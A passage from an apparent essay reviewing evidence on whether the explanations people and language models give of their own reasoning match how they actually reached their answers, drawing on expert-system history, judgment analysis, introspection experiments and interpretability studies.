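The token that the model writes carries far less information. A choice from a vocabulary of $V$ tokens conveys at most $\log_2 V$ bits, which is about 16.6 bits for a vocabulary of 100,000. The exact size hardly matters, because doubling the vocabulary adds only one bit. At 16.6 bits per token, writing out the lists for a single token would take about 316,000 tokens.

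A complete report would also have to describe how the report itself was produced. Each token in it requires another forward pass, which adds another 327,680 values to report, and reporting those requires still more passes. Unlike the steps in Ryle's regress, these extra passes come after the answer, so the model can stop at any point. Its report will be incomplete, but everything in it may be true. For example, the statement "I got to Austin by way of Texas" can be true even if the model never describes how it wrote that sentence.

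Nobody needs a report of all the values, since a researcher with the weights and the text can recompute them. A useful report gives the few facts she wants in terms she understands, and these can be very short. For example, identifying which of the fifty American states was the intermediate step takes fewer than 6 bits, much less than one token can carry.

Limited capacity should therefore cause a model to omit steps from its report. It can't explain why a report names the wrong method, because a model that wrote "long multiplication" had room to write "difference of squares" instead.

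### Which earlier steps a model can reach

When a language model writes an explanation, it can use results from its earlier computation, but the transformer, the standard design for such models, limits which results each layer can use. Through attention, a layer can use the output of the layer below it at earlier tokens. A result computed at one layer is therefore available at later tokens, but only to higher layers.

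Suppose layer 10 of a 64-layer model computes "Texas" while the model answers a question about Dallas. Layers 11 to 64 can use that result at every later token. Layer 40 can read it from the running total that the earlier pass built up by layer 39, provided nothing in between has overwritten it. A result from layer 60 can reach only the top four layers at later tokens, which leaves little computation for putting it into words. A result from layer 64 can influence later tokens only through the token the model writes. Writing is also the only way to return a result to lower layers. Once the model has written "Texas", the next pass takes in that word at the bottom layer.

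Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku planned a rhyme before writing the second line of a couplet. The first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the second ended in "rabbit". At the line break between them, they found activity that represented "rabbit" and "habit". When they suppressed this activity and added activity for "green", the probabilities for the last word of the second line changed. Making the same change at other tokens had no effect. A plan the model had not written down had therefore influenced a word several tokens later. They found planned words in only about half the poems they investigated, though their tools may have missed some.

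A model may fail to report information that is present in its own activations. Rubin and colleagues altered OLMo's activations at one of nine sentences, without changing the wording, and asked the model which sentence they had altered. Early in training, a probe reading the activations at the point where the model would answer identified the sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were right 11.1% of the time, which is chance. In the finished base model, the probe scored 99.1% and the model 89.6%. The information was therefore present at the point of answering long before the model could report it, and a weaker trace was there even before training began. However, the alterations were four times as large as a typical activation, so the model's later success doesn't show that it could report an ordinary step in its reasoning.

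To find out whether an explanation draws on an earlier step, a researcher can change that step inside the model and see whether the explanation changes too. She has to keep the original answer in the text when she asks for the explanation. Otherwise, swapping Texas for California would also change the answer from Austin to Sacramento, and the model might mention California only because it had read "Sacramento".

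## Experts' stated rules compared with their decisions

A researcher can record what a doctor says about his decisions and compare it with the decisions he makes, though she can't swap one step of his reasoning for another, as she can in a model. Programmers did both on a large scale in the 1970s and 1980s while building expert systems from rules that specialists gave them.

A programmer would interview an expert, turn his answers into if-then rules, run the program on some cases and compare its decisions with his. If the decisions differed, either the expert had left something out or the programmer had misunderstood him. If they matched, the stated rules were good enough for those cases. A match didn't show that the expert had followed the rules, because he might have reached his decisions another way.

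### The bottleneck, and some systems that got through it

In 1977 Edward Feigenbaum, a leading builder of expert systems, called the acquisition of knowledge the critical bottleneck in AI. Interviews were slow, and new cases kept revealing conditions that the expert hadn't mentioned. In 1980 Ryszard Michalski and Richard Chilausky compared two sets of rules for diagnosing soybean diseases, one from a plant pathologist and one that a program derived from a few hundred diagnosed cases. On new cases, the pathologist's rules put the correct disease first about 72% of the time, and the program's rules about 98%. Better rules therefore existed than the ones he had stated, but the comparison doesn't show that he used them himself when he examined a plant.

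Other systems did well with stated rules. MYCIN, a Stanford program, diagnosed serious infections and recommended antibiotics. In 1979 Victor Yu and colleagues asked eight outside specialists to judge treatments for ten meningitis patients without knowing who had chosen them. They found MYCIN's choices acceptable 65% of the time, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for five infectious-disease experts at Stanford. From about 1980 the computer maker Digital used another expert system, R1, to work out which parts a customer's order needed.

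These successes are evidence against Dreyfus's view that rules can't capture skilled judgement at all. They are weaker evidence that experts can recite what they know. MYCIN's builders revised its rules over several years by running cases and asking doctors what had gone wrong. R1 had an easier subject than most, because engineers had designed the parts to fit together and had already written down much of how they did so.

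### An exact record without the reasons

MYCIN could also explain itself. In *Explanation Capabilities of Production-Based Consultation Systems* (1977), its builders Scott, Clancey and colleagues expected people to accept a program's advice more readily if the program could explain it. A user could answer one of MYCIN's questions by typing WHY. Clancey, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, gives an example in which MYCIN asks whether a patient is a "compromised host", meaning someone with weak defences against infection. The first WHY brings up a rule that uses the answer to decide whether the patient is immunosuppressed. A second WHY brings up a rule that uses that conclusion to decide whether the patient has received steroids, and a third shows that steroids would point towards certain bacteria as the cause of the meningitis.

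Users could ask MYCIN HOW questions to trace a conclusion back to its grounds. When a user asked how it had determined that the patient had not received steroids, MYCIN gave the rule it had applied and the last question it had asked before reaching that conclusion.

MYCIN's explanations were faithful at the level of rules, because the program produced them by looking up the rules it was using. Few self-reports by people or language models are so directly connected to the process they describe. Yet when Clancey tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students, he was surprised by how little the explanations helped them.

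MYCIN couldn't explain the order of its questions. It tried its rules in numerical order, so it asked about alcoholism (rule 535) before steroids (rule 543). A student might wrongly suppose that a doctor had judged alcoholism the more important clue. Elsewhere the order did reflect a doctor's plan, such as establishing that the infection was meningitis before asking whether it was bacterial, but MYCIN had no record of the plan.

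Clancey's best-known example is a rule in MYCIN: "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." The rule was written because the antibiotic settles in a child's developing bones and can permanently blacken the teeth, but MYCIN contained none of this information. When it ruled out tetracycline for a five-year-old, it could report the patient's age as the reason, and that was a complete account of what it had done.

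Clancey's team asked physicians to justify rules that they believed and followed. He reports that "they very often can't explain why the rules are correct". Other justifications came so slowly and tentatively that he doubted the doctors were describing steps they consciously took. He thought they didn't need to take those steps, since tetracycline, for example, harms every young child's teeth in the same way and a doctor gains nothing by working through the chemistry for each patient. A doctor who says "I avoided tetracycline because it would stain her teeth" may therefore be giving an excellent justification for the decision while misdescribing how they reached it.

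The justification for a rule can also be false when the rule is sound. Medical students learned that low glucose in the spinal fluid suggests bacterial meningitis, and they remembered this by thinking of "bacteria eating glucose". Biologists later discredited that explanation, but low glucose is still a sign of the disease.

According to Clancey, doctors did reason about causes when a finding was unusual. A doctor who found a mouth bacterium in a patient's heart would ask how it had got there, and whether the patient had recently had dental work. This fits the prediction that experts recover their steps when an unfamiliar problem slows them down, though Clancey only described what he saw and did not measure it. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), he wrote that his group had once thought of a rule's justification as objective documentation of why the rule is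 correct. He now called it a "post-hoc design rationale", which helps people understand why someone wrote the rule and improve it later.

### Fitting a formula to a judge

An expert system tests a whole set of rules at once. Psychologists developed a narrower test, called policy capturing or judgment analysis, which fits a formula to a judge's decisions and asks only how much each piece of information, or cue, counts. Beckstead (2007), in *A note on determining the number of cues used in judgment analysis*, describes the usual formula:

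$$Y = b_0 + b_1X_1 + b_2X_2 + \dots + b_kX_k + e.$$

Here $Y$ is the judgement, $X_1$ to $X_k$ are the values of the $k$ cues, and $e$ is the difference between the actual judgement and the formula's prediction. Each weight $b_i$ is the change in the predicted judgement when $X_i$ rises by one unit and the other cues stay the same. Linear regression finds the weights that minimize the sum of the squared errors.

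Suppose the loan officer from earlier scores four applications out of 100.

| Payment record | Income | Her score | Formula's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | High | 82 | 81 |
| Clean | Low | 70 | 71 |
| Missed payments | High | 40 | 41 |
| Missed payments | Low | 32 | 31 |

Applications with a clean record average 76 and the others average 36, so a clean record is worth 40 points. High incomes average 61 and low ones 51, so a high income is worth 10. The fitted formula is

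$$Y = 31 + 40\,(\text{clean record}) + 10\,(\text{high income}),$$

where each cue counts as 1 if present and 0 if not. Payments account for 40 of the 50 points at stake, or 80%. If she says that she gave payments 60% of the weight and income 40%, she has the order right but overstates the role of income. A real study needs many more cases than four, because people don't score the same application identically every time.

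Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reviewed the early studies of this kind in 1971. They found large differences between the weights people stated and the weights fitted to their judgements. Like the loan officer, people overstated the influence of minor cues and understated that of the few cues that dominated their judgements. Beckstead says it is widely accepted in the field that people have poor insight into their own judgements.

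In a study published in 1970, Lewis Goldberg built a formula to imitate each of 29 clinical psychologists, who had all judged from personality-test profiles whether 861 patients were neurotic or psychotic. For most of the clinicians, the formula agreed with the patients' actual diagnoses slightly more often than the clinician did. The study is often cited as evidence for how well fitted formulas work, though researchers more often fit a formula to the outcome they want to predict than to a person's judgments. A formula of the more common kind, described in Bishop and Trout's *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, uses a vintage's age and weather to predict the auction price of mature Bordeaux, and it does better than expert tasters.

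A formula fitted to a clinician's judgments can predict outcomes better than the clinician does. The usual explanation is that the clinician gets tired or distracted and judges similar profiles differently, while the formula applies the same weights every time. But the formula's accuracy is little evidence that its weights match the clinician's. In 1974 Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan tested formulas with random weights, requiring only that each cue count in the right direction. On average, these formulas predicted about as well as the ones fitted to the judges.

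### What the weights can't settle

These studies check the weights people report against fitted weights, so any doubt about the fitted weights also casts doubt on the finding that people misreport. The most familiar problem is that cues are often correlated. Suppose every applicant with a clean payment record also has a high income, and every applicant with missed payments has a low one. The loan officer scores the first group 81 and the second 31. A formula that gives 40 points for a clean record and 10 for a high income fits these scores perfectly, but so does one that gives 10 for a clean record and 40 for a high income, and more applications like these would not show which is right.

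A researcher can avoid this by inventing applications in which the cues vary independently. But some of these will be strange, such as one from a millionaire who keeps missing small payments, and the loan officer may not judge them the way she judges real ones.

The weights also depend on which cases the researcher picks. If the high and low incomes had been three times as far apart, income might have been worth 30 points instead of 10, raising its share from 20% to 43% even though she treated each pound of income the same way. When she says "40%", she may be thinking of all the applicants she has met, whose incomes vary more than those in the experiment.

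Beckstead himself objects that many researchers count a cue as ignored unless its weight is statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce a weight so far from zero. In one of his examples, a judge has rated 30 cases with six cues, and one cue's weight falls just short of significance. These researchers would record that cue as unused, but if its true effect were as large as the estimate, the test would miss it about 58% of the time.

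Beckstead suggests that a 1978 study of seven livestock judges underestimated how many cues they used when they rated breeding pigs from photographs. The judges appeared to use about ten of eleven cues when they rated 128 written descriptions, but only about one when they made 16 ratings of photographs. The researchers attributed the difference to correlations among the cues in the photographs. Beckstead points out that many cues were more strongly related to the ratings of the photographs than to those of the descriptions, but that with only 16 ratings few of them could reach statistical significance. Another common finding, that people claim to use more cues than they do, may also come partly from tests too weak to detect the cues.

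People also do better when they can recognise an answer instead of producing it. Reilly and Doherty showed students several sets of fitted weights and asked each student to pick out her own. Seven of 11 succeeded in a study published in 1989, and 35 of 77 in another published in 1992. Reilly and Doherty suggested that people may know how they judge but not how to express it in numbers, which would explain some of the poor insight found in earlier studies.

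Beckstead objects that the students had help. The researchers had replaced every non-significant weight with a zero, and most students said they had looked for the pattern of zeros. A different threshold for significance would have changed the pattern and perhaps the results. This is a fair criticism of the success rates. But the zeros came from each student's own judgements, so a student could use them only if she had some idea which cues had mattered little to her. She didn't need to know how much the other cues counted. A study of 32 physicians supports this. The doctors said they used every cue that had a significant weight. Their only apparent mistakes were calling some cues important when the weights were not significant, which a weak statistical test would also produce.

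In *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions*, Cash and Oppenheimer (2024) tried to measure more accurately both the weights people report and the weights their choices imply. Participants made 14 choices, each among three imaginary homes that differed on six features, and then divided 100% among the features. The instructions asked them to recall the weights they had just used, not to say what matters in a home. Older studies often needed over a hundred judgements from each person, which may have tired people into using simpler rules. The newer statistical method needs only 14 choices, and it can represent someone who wants a house that is neither too small nor too large. It does so partly by using data from the other participants, so it could misjudge someone who has unusual tastes and reports them correctly. In one of the three studies, people whose stated weights were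 closer to the estimates were also happier with their choices, which Cash and Oppenheimer treat as suggestive evidence that the test measures something real. Researchers have since asked language models to report their own decision weights.

### A skill that needed an outsider to describe it

Policy capturing requires the researcher to know the cues in advance, but an expert's skill often lies in seeing a cue that nobody has named. The standard example is the chick sexer, who sorts newly hatched chicks by sex by glancing at their undersides. Horsey (2002), in *The art of chicken sexing*, reports that expert sexers say they have no idea how they decide in many cases.

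For *Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (1987), Biederman and Shiffrar interviewed five professional chick sexers, who put their best accuracy at about 99.4%, at a rate of nearly a thousand birds an hour. They said it took about two and a half months to reach 95% accuracy and between two and six years to reach their peak. They had trained on live birds while experts checked their decisions, and none remembered seeing a simple diagram of what to look for.

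Biederman and Shiffrar watched another chick sexer, Heimer Carlson, who had sorted some 55 million chicks in 50 years. They gave him 18 photographs and asked him to circle the part that mattered on each. He circled a bump about the size of a pinhead. They compared the circled areas and noticed that the bump was rounded outwards in males and flat or hollow in females. When they showed Carlson a sketch of the difference, he agreed that it distinguished the sexes.

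To test the rule, they asked 36 students and academics with no experience to sort the photographs, half of which showed males. Half of the participants then spent about a minute reading a page that told them where to look and what shape to look for. Their accuracy rose from 60.5% to 84%. The other half tried again without reading the page, and their accuracy fell from 59% to 54%. The five professionals scored 72% on the same photographs.

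Reading the page had not made the beginners better than the professionals at the job. The photographs showed mostly rare and difficult types, and a sexer with a live chick can gently squeeze the bump and watch how it changes. Handling the chick is also a skill that the page did not teach. The pattern of mistakes is better evidence of how the professionals decide. The correlation between the two groups' scores on each photograph rose from 0.21 before the beginners read the page to 0.82 afterwards, which means the two groups came to find largely the same photographs difficult. One photograph made a hollow female bump look rounded, and all five professionals called it male, as someone judging by the bump's shape would.

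So the professionals probably did use the shape of the bump, at least on these photographs, but the rule doesn't cover everything they did. They also spoke of learning many "types", and Biederman and Shiffrar think they recognised rare types individually when the shape was unclear. Describing those types would take many more pages, or an album of pictures.

The sexers may have been able to state more of this knowledge themselves than the story suggests. Some of them already described males as "round" and females as "pointy", and Carlson knew where to look. The researchers stated the contrast clearly and tested it. An outsider had to collect the information, but sexers could supply most of it when asked the right questions.

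### Asking a language model to find the rules

Language models may be able to do the outsider's work with less effort. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) tested this on mathematics tutoring. It used transcripts in which a child makes a mistake, with one reply from a novice tutor and one from an expert teacher. Other researchers had already interviewed four expert tutors and turned their answers into a three-step framework: infer the type of error, choose a strategy, and identify the intention behind it.

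Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o 320 of these transcripts and asked it to extract the expert teachers' thinking process. It listed eight steps, beginning with identifying the mistake and acknowledging the student's effort. They then had GPT-4o respond to new student mistakes, with different guides in its instructions, and score the responses from 0 to 10 for being useful, caring and human-sounding. Responses written with the list from the transcripts scored about 0.25 points higher than those written with the experts' framework.

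Human novices also benefited from the guides. The researchers recruited 500 adults with no experience of tutoring mathematics and kept the data from 456. Without a guide, the novices scored 0.84 points below the expert teachers. The gap was 0.43 points with the experts' framework and disappeared with the list from the transcripts, although the estimates are too imprecise to show that the novices had become as good as experts. Novices who used the list scored 0.52 points higher than those who used the framework.

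Most of this difference came from higher scores for caring. Novices' scores for usefulness did not differ significantly between the two guides. The first step on the list is to acknowledge the student's effort, and about 60% of the replies novices wrote with it opened with something like "Great job" or "Good try". In the experts' framework, encouragement is one of many options. The experts may have known that they encourage children, and the interviewers may have had no reason to make encouragement a separate step.

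It is also doubtful how much of the list came from the experts. Two sets of general teaching tips from university web pages scored about as well overall as the list, though they scored 0.4 and 0.6 points lower on usefulness. When Cho and colleagues repeated the experiment with two newer Claude models, the lists the models wrote with the transcripts were not significantly better than those they wrote without them. In the last of GPT-4o's eight steps, the tutor ends the interaction by praising the student's progress, yet each transcript stops after the tutor's first reply. GPT-4o could not have seen an expert do that, so it probably drew on what it had already learned about teaching.

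Eight experienced tutors rated a sample of answers, and their overall rankings agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's (a correlation of 0.71), but they agreed less on usefulness (0.54). With an older and weaker model, Claude 3 Haiku, the result reversed and the experts' framework did better. The study covers only one subject, and its single short session can't show whether the novices kept what they learned.

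The title claims that the models *explain experts*, but the experiments don't test that directly. GPT-4o's answers with the list scored 0.68 points higher than the answers the expert teachers had written. If the list accurately described how those teachers think, following it should produce answers like theirs, including their faults. Cho and colleagues show that the list is good advice. They could test whether it also describes the experts by using it to predict which of several replies a particular teacher would choose, much as the chick-sexing study compared the mistakes of beginners and professionals picture by picture.

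## Experiments in which people explain their own answers

A researcher who studies an expert's past decisions has to use patterns in those decisions to infer what influenced the expert. In an experiment, the researcher can introduce an influence and see whether people mention it when they explain their answers. Other researchers now do the same with language models.

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed many experiments of this sort and added several of their own. They concluded that people may have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements and choices. Psychologists and philosophers have argued about that conclusion ever since, and much of the argument has been about details of the experiments.

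### Influences that people miss

In what looked like a consumer survey, Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 people which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave its position as a reason. When the interviewer asked directly whether position had mattered, virtually everyone said it had not. Nisbett and Wilson were surprised by the effect, because they had been trying to influence the choices through the smell of the clothes.

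We can't tell from this result which of these people were wrong. Suppose that 20 of the 52 chose the last pair. If position made no difference, about 13 people would have chosen each pair. Position would therefore explain about 7 of the 20 choices, and the other 13 people might have been right to deny that it influenced them.

In another experiment, Nisbett and Wilson asked 81 students to memorise pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later to name, for example, a detergent. Learning related pairs raised the frequency of the expected answers, such as Tide, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason. They said instead that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

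When the experimenters suggested that the word pairs had affected them, about a third of the students agreed that they probably had. Nisbett and Wilson checked these answers by comparing the number of students who reported an influence with an estimate of the number actually influenced. For some words, none of the students who had been influenced said so. For another, the number reporting an influence was 244% of the estimate, so many of them must have been wrong.

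People also named influences that had no effect. In one experiment, 152 students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some read a version without the description of the baby's messy crib. The experimenters found no difference in how much the two versions moved readers, yet 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the passage's impact.

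Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so these experiments can't show how often people are wrong in daily life. They added that their own predictions about what would influence participants were no better than the participants' reports. Most of the things they expected to matter had no effect, and many that they had expected to be irrelevant did influence people.

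Nisbett and Wilson's best evidence about problem solving came from an experiment that Norman Maier published in 1931. Participants had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart to reach one while holding the other. There were several solutions, and the hardest was to tie a weight to one cord and set it swinging. When people got stuck, Maier walked past and casually set a cord in motion, and they typically found this solution within 45 seconds. When asked how they had thought of it, they said things like "It just dawned on me." One participant, a psychology professor, described imagining monkeys swinging from trees.

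After persistent questioning, slightly less than a third mentioned the moving cord. Before giving some people this hint, Maier twirled a weight on a cord, which he had found did not help. All of them credited the twirled weight and denied that the moving cord had played any part. A weight on a cord looks more like the solution than a moving cord does, so they seem to have chosen the more plausible cause. The people who correctly mentioned the moving cord may also have chosen the cause that seemed most plausible to them.

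### Products of thought and guesses about causes

Nisbett and Wilson accepted that a person knows what she is attending to, what she feels and what she plans to do, and that she can often report intermediate results, such as the professor's monkeys. But they held that she cannot observe the process that leads from one of these to the next. When someone asks her why she did something, she judges which causes would be plausible, using theories she shares with other people.

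Suppose a man says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there. On this account, he arrived at that explanation by asking himself why people in general enjoy parties. The only private information he needed was that the people he dislikes most weren't there.

A person's explanation of his own response may well be right. If a stranger hits someone and walks away, the victim will correctly explain why he dislikes the stranger. Nisbett and Wilson expected reports to be accurate when the real cause is plausible and easy to notice, and no other plausible cause competes with it. An accurate report is therefore not enough to show that a person has access to the process behind his response. They proposed a stricter test, in which the person must explain the response more accurately than an observer who knows only a general description of the situation.

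Bibb Latané and John Darley found that people are less likely to help someone in distress when more bystanders are present. Their participants denied that the other bystanders had influenced them. People who read about the experiments also predicted that bystanders would make no difference.

Nisbett and Nancy Bellows made the comparison in more detail. They gave women a file about an applicant for a job at a crisis centre and varied five facts: whether the file described her as attractive, praised her academic record, mentioned a car accident, and said she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The women rated the applicant and said how each fact had influenced their ratings. Observers who had not read the file guessed how such facts would influence their own ratings. In the table, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

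| Judgement of the applicant | Readers' reports compared with observers' guesses | Readers' reports compared with actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |

The readers were accurate about what affected their judgements of intelligence, but so were the observers, whose guesses had a correlation of 0.98 with the actual effects. Nisbett and Wilson suggested that everyone learns what is supposed to count as a sign of intelligence. On the other judgements, readers and observers made similar mistakes. That would be odd if the readers were consulting a memory of their own judgements, which the observers didn't have.

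### What a comparison of averages can hide

In 1978 Smith and Miller replied that several of these studies used the wrong statistical tests. They reanalysed Nisbett and Bellows's data and reported clear evidence that people had access to their mental processes.

The original comparison could have missed such access because it used averages. Suppose the spilled coffee made half of the readers like the applicant two points more, because it made her seem human, and the other half like her two points less. If every reader correctly reported the effect on them, the average effect and the average report would both be zero. An observer who guessed that the coffee made no difference would match the average exactly despite being wrong about every reader.

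Averaging also left only five pairs of numbers for each correlation, one for each fact about the applicant. By the usual formula, a correlation of −0.31 from five pairs is compatible with a true value from about −0.94 to 0.79. Nisbett and Wilson called the readers' accuracy on this judgement "literally nil", but five pairs are too few to show that.

The participants' task is also difficult, because a woman who reads about the spilled coffee never sees the same file without it and has to imagine how she would have rated the applicant in that case. A satirical note by Nihm, in *Self-reports on mental processes*, made fun of psychologists who conclude that people lack self-knowledge because they cannot identify what the experimenter varied. Still, anyone who says "the coffee didn't influence me" is making a claim about what would have happened without it. If she is confident but wrong, the difficulty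 of the question doesn't make her report any more reliable.

In *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981), Adair and Spinner objected that participants may pick up clues about what the experimenter expects. Asking about the messy crib, for instance, suggests that it mattered. Nisbett and Wilson had conceded that such clues might explain some of the influences people wrongly reported, and that people might have denied the influence of position to avoid looking silly.

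Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, assessed people individually rather than on average. Participants made 100 choices, each between two homes or two films that differed in nine features, and then reported how much weight they had given each feature. The researchers fitted a formula to each person's choices. Unlike most earlier researchers, they allowed for shortcuts, such as looking at only one feature, and found that only 40% of participants weighed all the features in the way earlier studies had assumed.

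The correlation between each person's reported and fitted weights averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. Some people scored well just by naming the one feature they had used, but excluding them lowered the averages only to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. People were worse at reporting which shortcuts they had taken.

Morris and colleagues then showed each person's choices to an observer and paid the observer for accurate guesses about how the person had chosen. The people themselves were more accurate than the observers. This result meets Nisbett and Wilson's stricter test, and these observers had far more information than those in 1977, who had only a general description.

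It is less clear that the participants had observed themselves choosing. Someone who has always hated traffic noise could have said so before seeing any of the homes, and Nisbett and Wilson never denied that people know such things about themselves. For studies of this kind, they suggested also asking people for their weights before they make any judgements. If the later report is no more accurate than the earlier one, people may just be repeating what they already knew about their tastes.

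The new results are also consistent with the stocking study. Morris and colleagues asked about features that people could see and had good reason to care about, whereas the stocking study concerned position on a table, which is not a feature of the stockings or a sensible reason to buy them.

### What counts as a process

Smith and Miller's more basic objection was that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the processes that people supposedly can't report, and that their claim was impossible to refute. Nisbett and Wilson's article illustrates the difficulty. When they asked an acquaintance how he had remembered his mother's maiden name, he said he had first thought of his uncle's surname, which was the same. They replied that he had confused an intermediate result with the process, since he hadn't explained how he remembered his uncle's surname.

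By that standard, nobody could report a process, because a critic could call any step a person described a result and ask how she got to it. But "I thought of my uncle's name first" is a claim about a step in his thinking, and it could be true or false. The same goes for the pupil who says she found 864 by taking 36 from 900. If such steps count as part of the process, people can report some of how they reached an answer, even on Nisbett and Wilson's position.

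The same problem affects the stocking study. In *Unconscious influences on decision making*, a 2014 review, Newell and Shanks follow Smith and Miller in arguing that position was probably not the immediate cause of anyone's choice. People looked at the stockings one pair at a time from left to right. Suppose they preferred each new pair unless it was worse than the one before. With four identical pairs, they would end up choosing the one on the far right. Someone who followed this rule would be right to say that she had compared quality and that position had played no part in her thinking. Newell and Shanks compare her to a person who views one flat a day from Monday to Thursday and picks the last one. It would be strange to say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced that person's choice.

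People's denial that position affected their choice therefore doesn't prove that they didn't know how they chose. They may have compared the pairs in turn and favoured the later one each time, but Nisbett and Wilson didn't ask whether they had. This rule is only a guess, and not everyone can have followed it strictly, because some people chose the first pair. Even if the participants described their comparison correctly, they were wrong to believe that one pair was better, since all four were the same. Because of this mistake, *Stranger than Fiction*, an article on everyday confabulation, discusses the stocking study as an example.

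Newell and Shanks concluded from a wider review that there is little convincing evidence of unconscious influences on decisions. Sher and Winkielman (2014) replied that the review had understated the evidence, and argued that the way the mind is organised makes it likely that people use some information they cannot report.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article, argues that sceptics have misread the stocking study in two ways. They ask whether people know the causes of a decision when they should ask whether people know the decision-making process itself. They also mistake reasoning about a decision, or looking back on it, for introspection. These distinctions limit what the study can prove, since the interviewer asked people for their reasons only after they had chosen. But the distinctions don't help someone who has to rely on the answer, because a shopper's false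 reason for her choice is false whether she got it by introspection, memory or reasoning.

### Reasons that fit any answer

A report is harder to explain away when the same person gives two that conflict. Peter Wason devised a logic task with four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. Suppose the cards show B, L, 3 and 7, and the rule is "If there is a B on one side, there is a 3 on the other." Participants choose the cards they must turn over to find out whether the rule is true.

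The right choice is B and 7, because a 7 with a B behind it would break the rule. The 3 can't break it, whatever is on the back. But many people choose B and 3. If the rule is instead that a B must *not* have a 3 behind it, B and 3 is correct, and most people choose it.

In 1975 Wason and Jonathan Evans gave the same people both versions and asked for their reasons. On the "not" version, people tended to explain, correctly, that a B with a 3 would prove the rule false. On the ordinary version they chose the matching cards again, but said they were trying to prove the rule true. If they had been looking for cards that could break the rule, they should have turned over the 7. Evans and Wason suggested that people picked the cards named in the rule and then found reasons for them.

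*Rationalization in a Reasoning Task* (1976) reports an experiment in which people were given a problem along with a supposed solution. Different groups received different solutions, some of them wrong. People readily explained why the solution they had been given was right, and were confident in their explanations. This shows how easily people can justify an answer, but the experimenters had told them the answer was correct and hadn't asked how they would have reached it. The 1975 experiment is better evidence about self-reports because people were explaining their own choices.

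Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) asked people to explain choices they hadn't made, without telling them that the choices weren't theirs. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, 120 people looked at pairs of photographs of women and pointed to the face they found more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter then handed them the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it. On three of the 15 trials, he used a conjuring trick to hand them the other photograph and asked the same question.

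People noticed 13% of the swaps at the time, and no more than 26% even when the researchers counted everyone who later said they had suspected something. People who missed a swap explained why they preferred a face they had just turned down. One man said he liked the woman's earrings, though the woman he had chosen wore none. On average, these explanations were about as detailed, emotional and certain as the ones people gave for their real choices. Researchers have since applied the method to political opinions, as in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*.

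Johansson and Hall's result doesn't prove that the explanations of real choices were false. The man was looking at a photograph, so he may have thought he was being asked what he liked about the woman in it, and he may have liked her earrings. Some people gave reasons that fitted only the face they had first chosen, so they probably remembered something about their original choice. But if people can explain a choice they never made as well as one they did, a listener can't tell from the explanation alone whether it is true.

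### Reports made while thinking

Ericsson and Simon thought that many of these failures came from the questions. In their model, people can report what they are attending to while it is still in short-term memory. Someone who multiplies 17 by 45 in her head might be holding "7 times 45", the 3 she carries, and the intermediate result 315. She can say these aloud. She can't say how she knew that 7 times 5 is 35, because she retrieved that answer from long-term memory without attending to any steps.

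The model also explains why reports depend on what people must do to produce them. If a thought is already in words, they can speak it with little effort. If it is an image, putting it into words takes time, and they may leave it out when the task gets hard. If an experimenter asks for reasons, they have to think about things they would otherwise have ignored, which can change how they solve the problem. Once they have finished, some of their thoughts may still be in short-term memory, but they must retrieve the rest. After many similar problems, they may confuse one with another or describe how one ought to solve such problems.

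Ericsson and Simon expected people in the stocking study to give poor answers about position because they had probably never attended to it. Nisbett and Wilson expected the same failure for a different reason. The two sides disagree more about what people can report while solving a task step by step.

Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989) tested the model in *The validity of verbal protocols*. They had 24 students unscramble anagrams, add three-digit numbers, complete patterns of shapes, and choose between gambles. Each student worked silently on one task, thought aloud on another, and gave a report immediately after each problem on the rest.

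For the gambles, students had to work out which of two options had the higher average payoff. A typical choice was between a 32% chance of $6.90, worth about $2.21 on average, and a 54% chance of $4.30, worth about $2.32. Thinking aloud raised accuracy on this task by 20 percentage points but lowered it on addition by 14. It made no significant difference to accuracy on anagrams or patterns, though people took 44% longer on the anagrams.

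The drop in addition fits the model, because the students already had to hold several numbers in mind. But thinking aloud affected the gambles and not the patterns, whereas the model predicted that it would leave the gambles unaffected and might interfere with the patterns, since people had to put shapes into words. Russo and colleagues suggested that students who knew someone was listening did the tedious multiplications instead of taking shortcuts, though they had no direct evidence of this.

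Two tasks are too few to show that thinking aloud usually changes performance. Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best pooled 94 studies in 2011 and found that, on average, it had almost no effect on accuracy. It may still help on some tasks and hurt on others, which researchers can easily check by including a group that works in silence, as Russo and colleagues advise.

Their results were worse for reports given afterwards. Students who had only their own answer in front of them made fewer statements than students who had thought aloud, averaging 4.6 instead of 17.7 on the patterns and 7.6 instead of 10.1 on addition. On addition they lost 82% of the early steps but only 30% of the later ones, even though they reported immediately after each problem.

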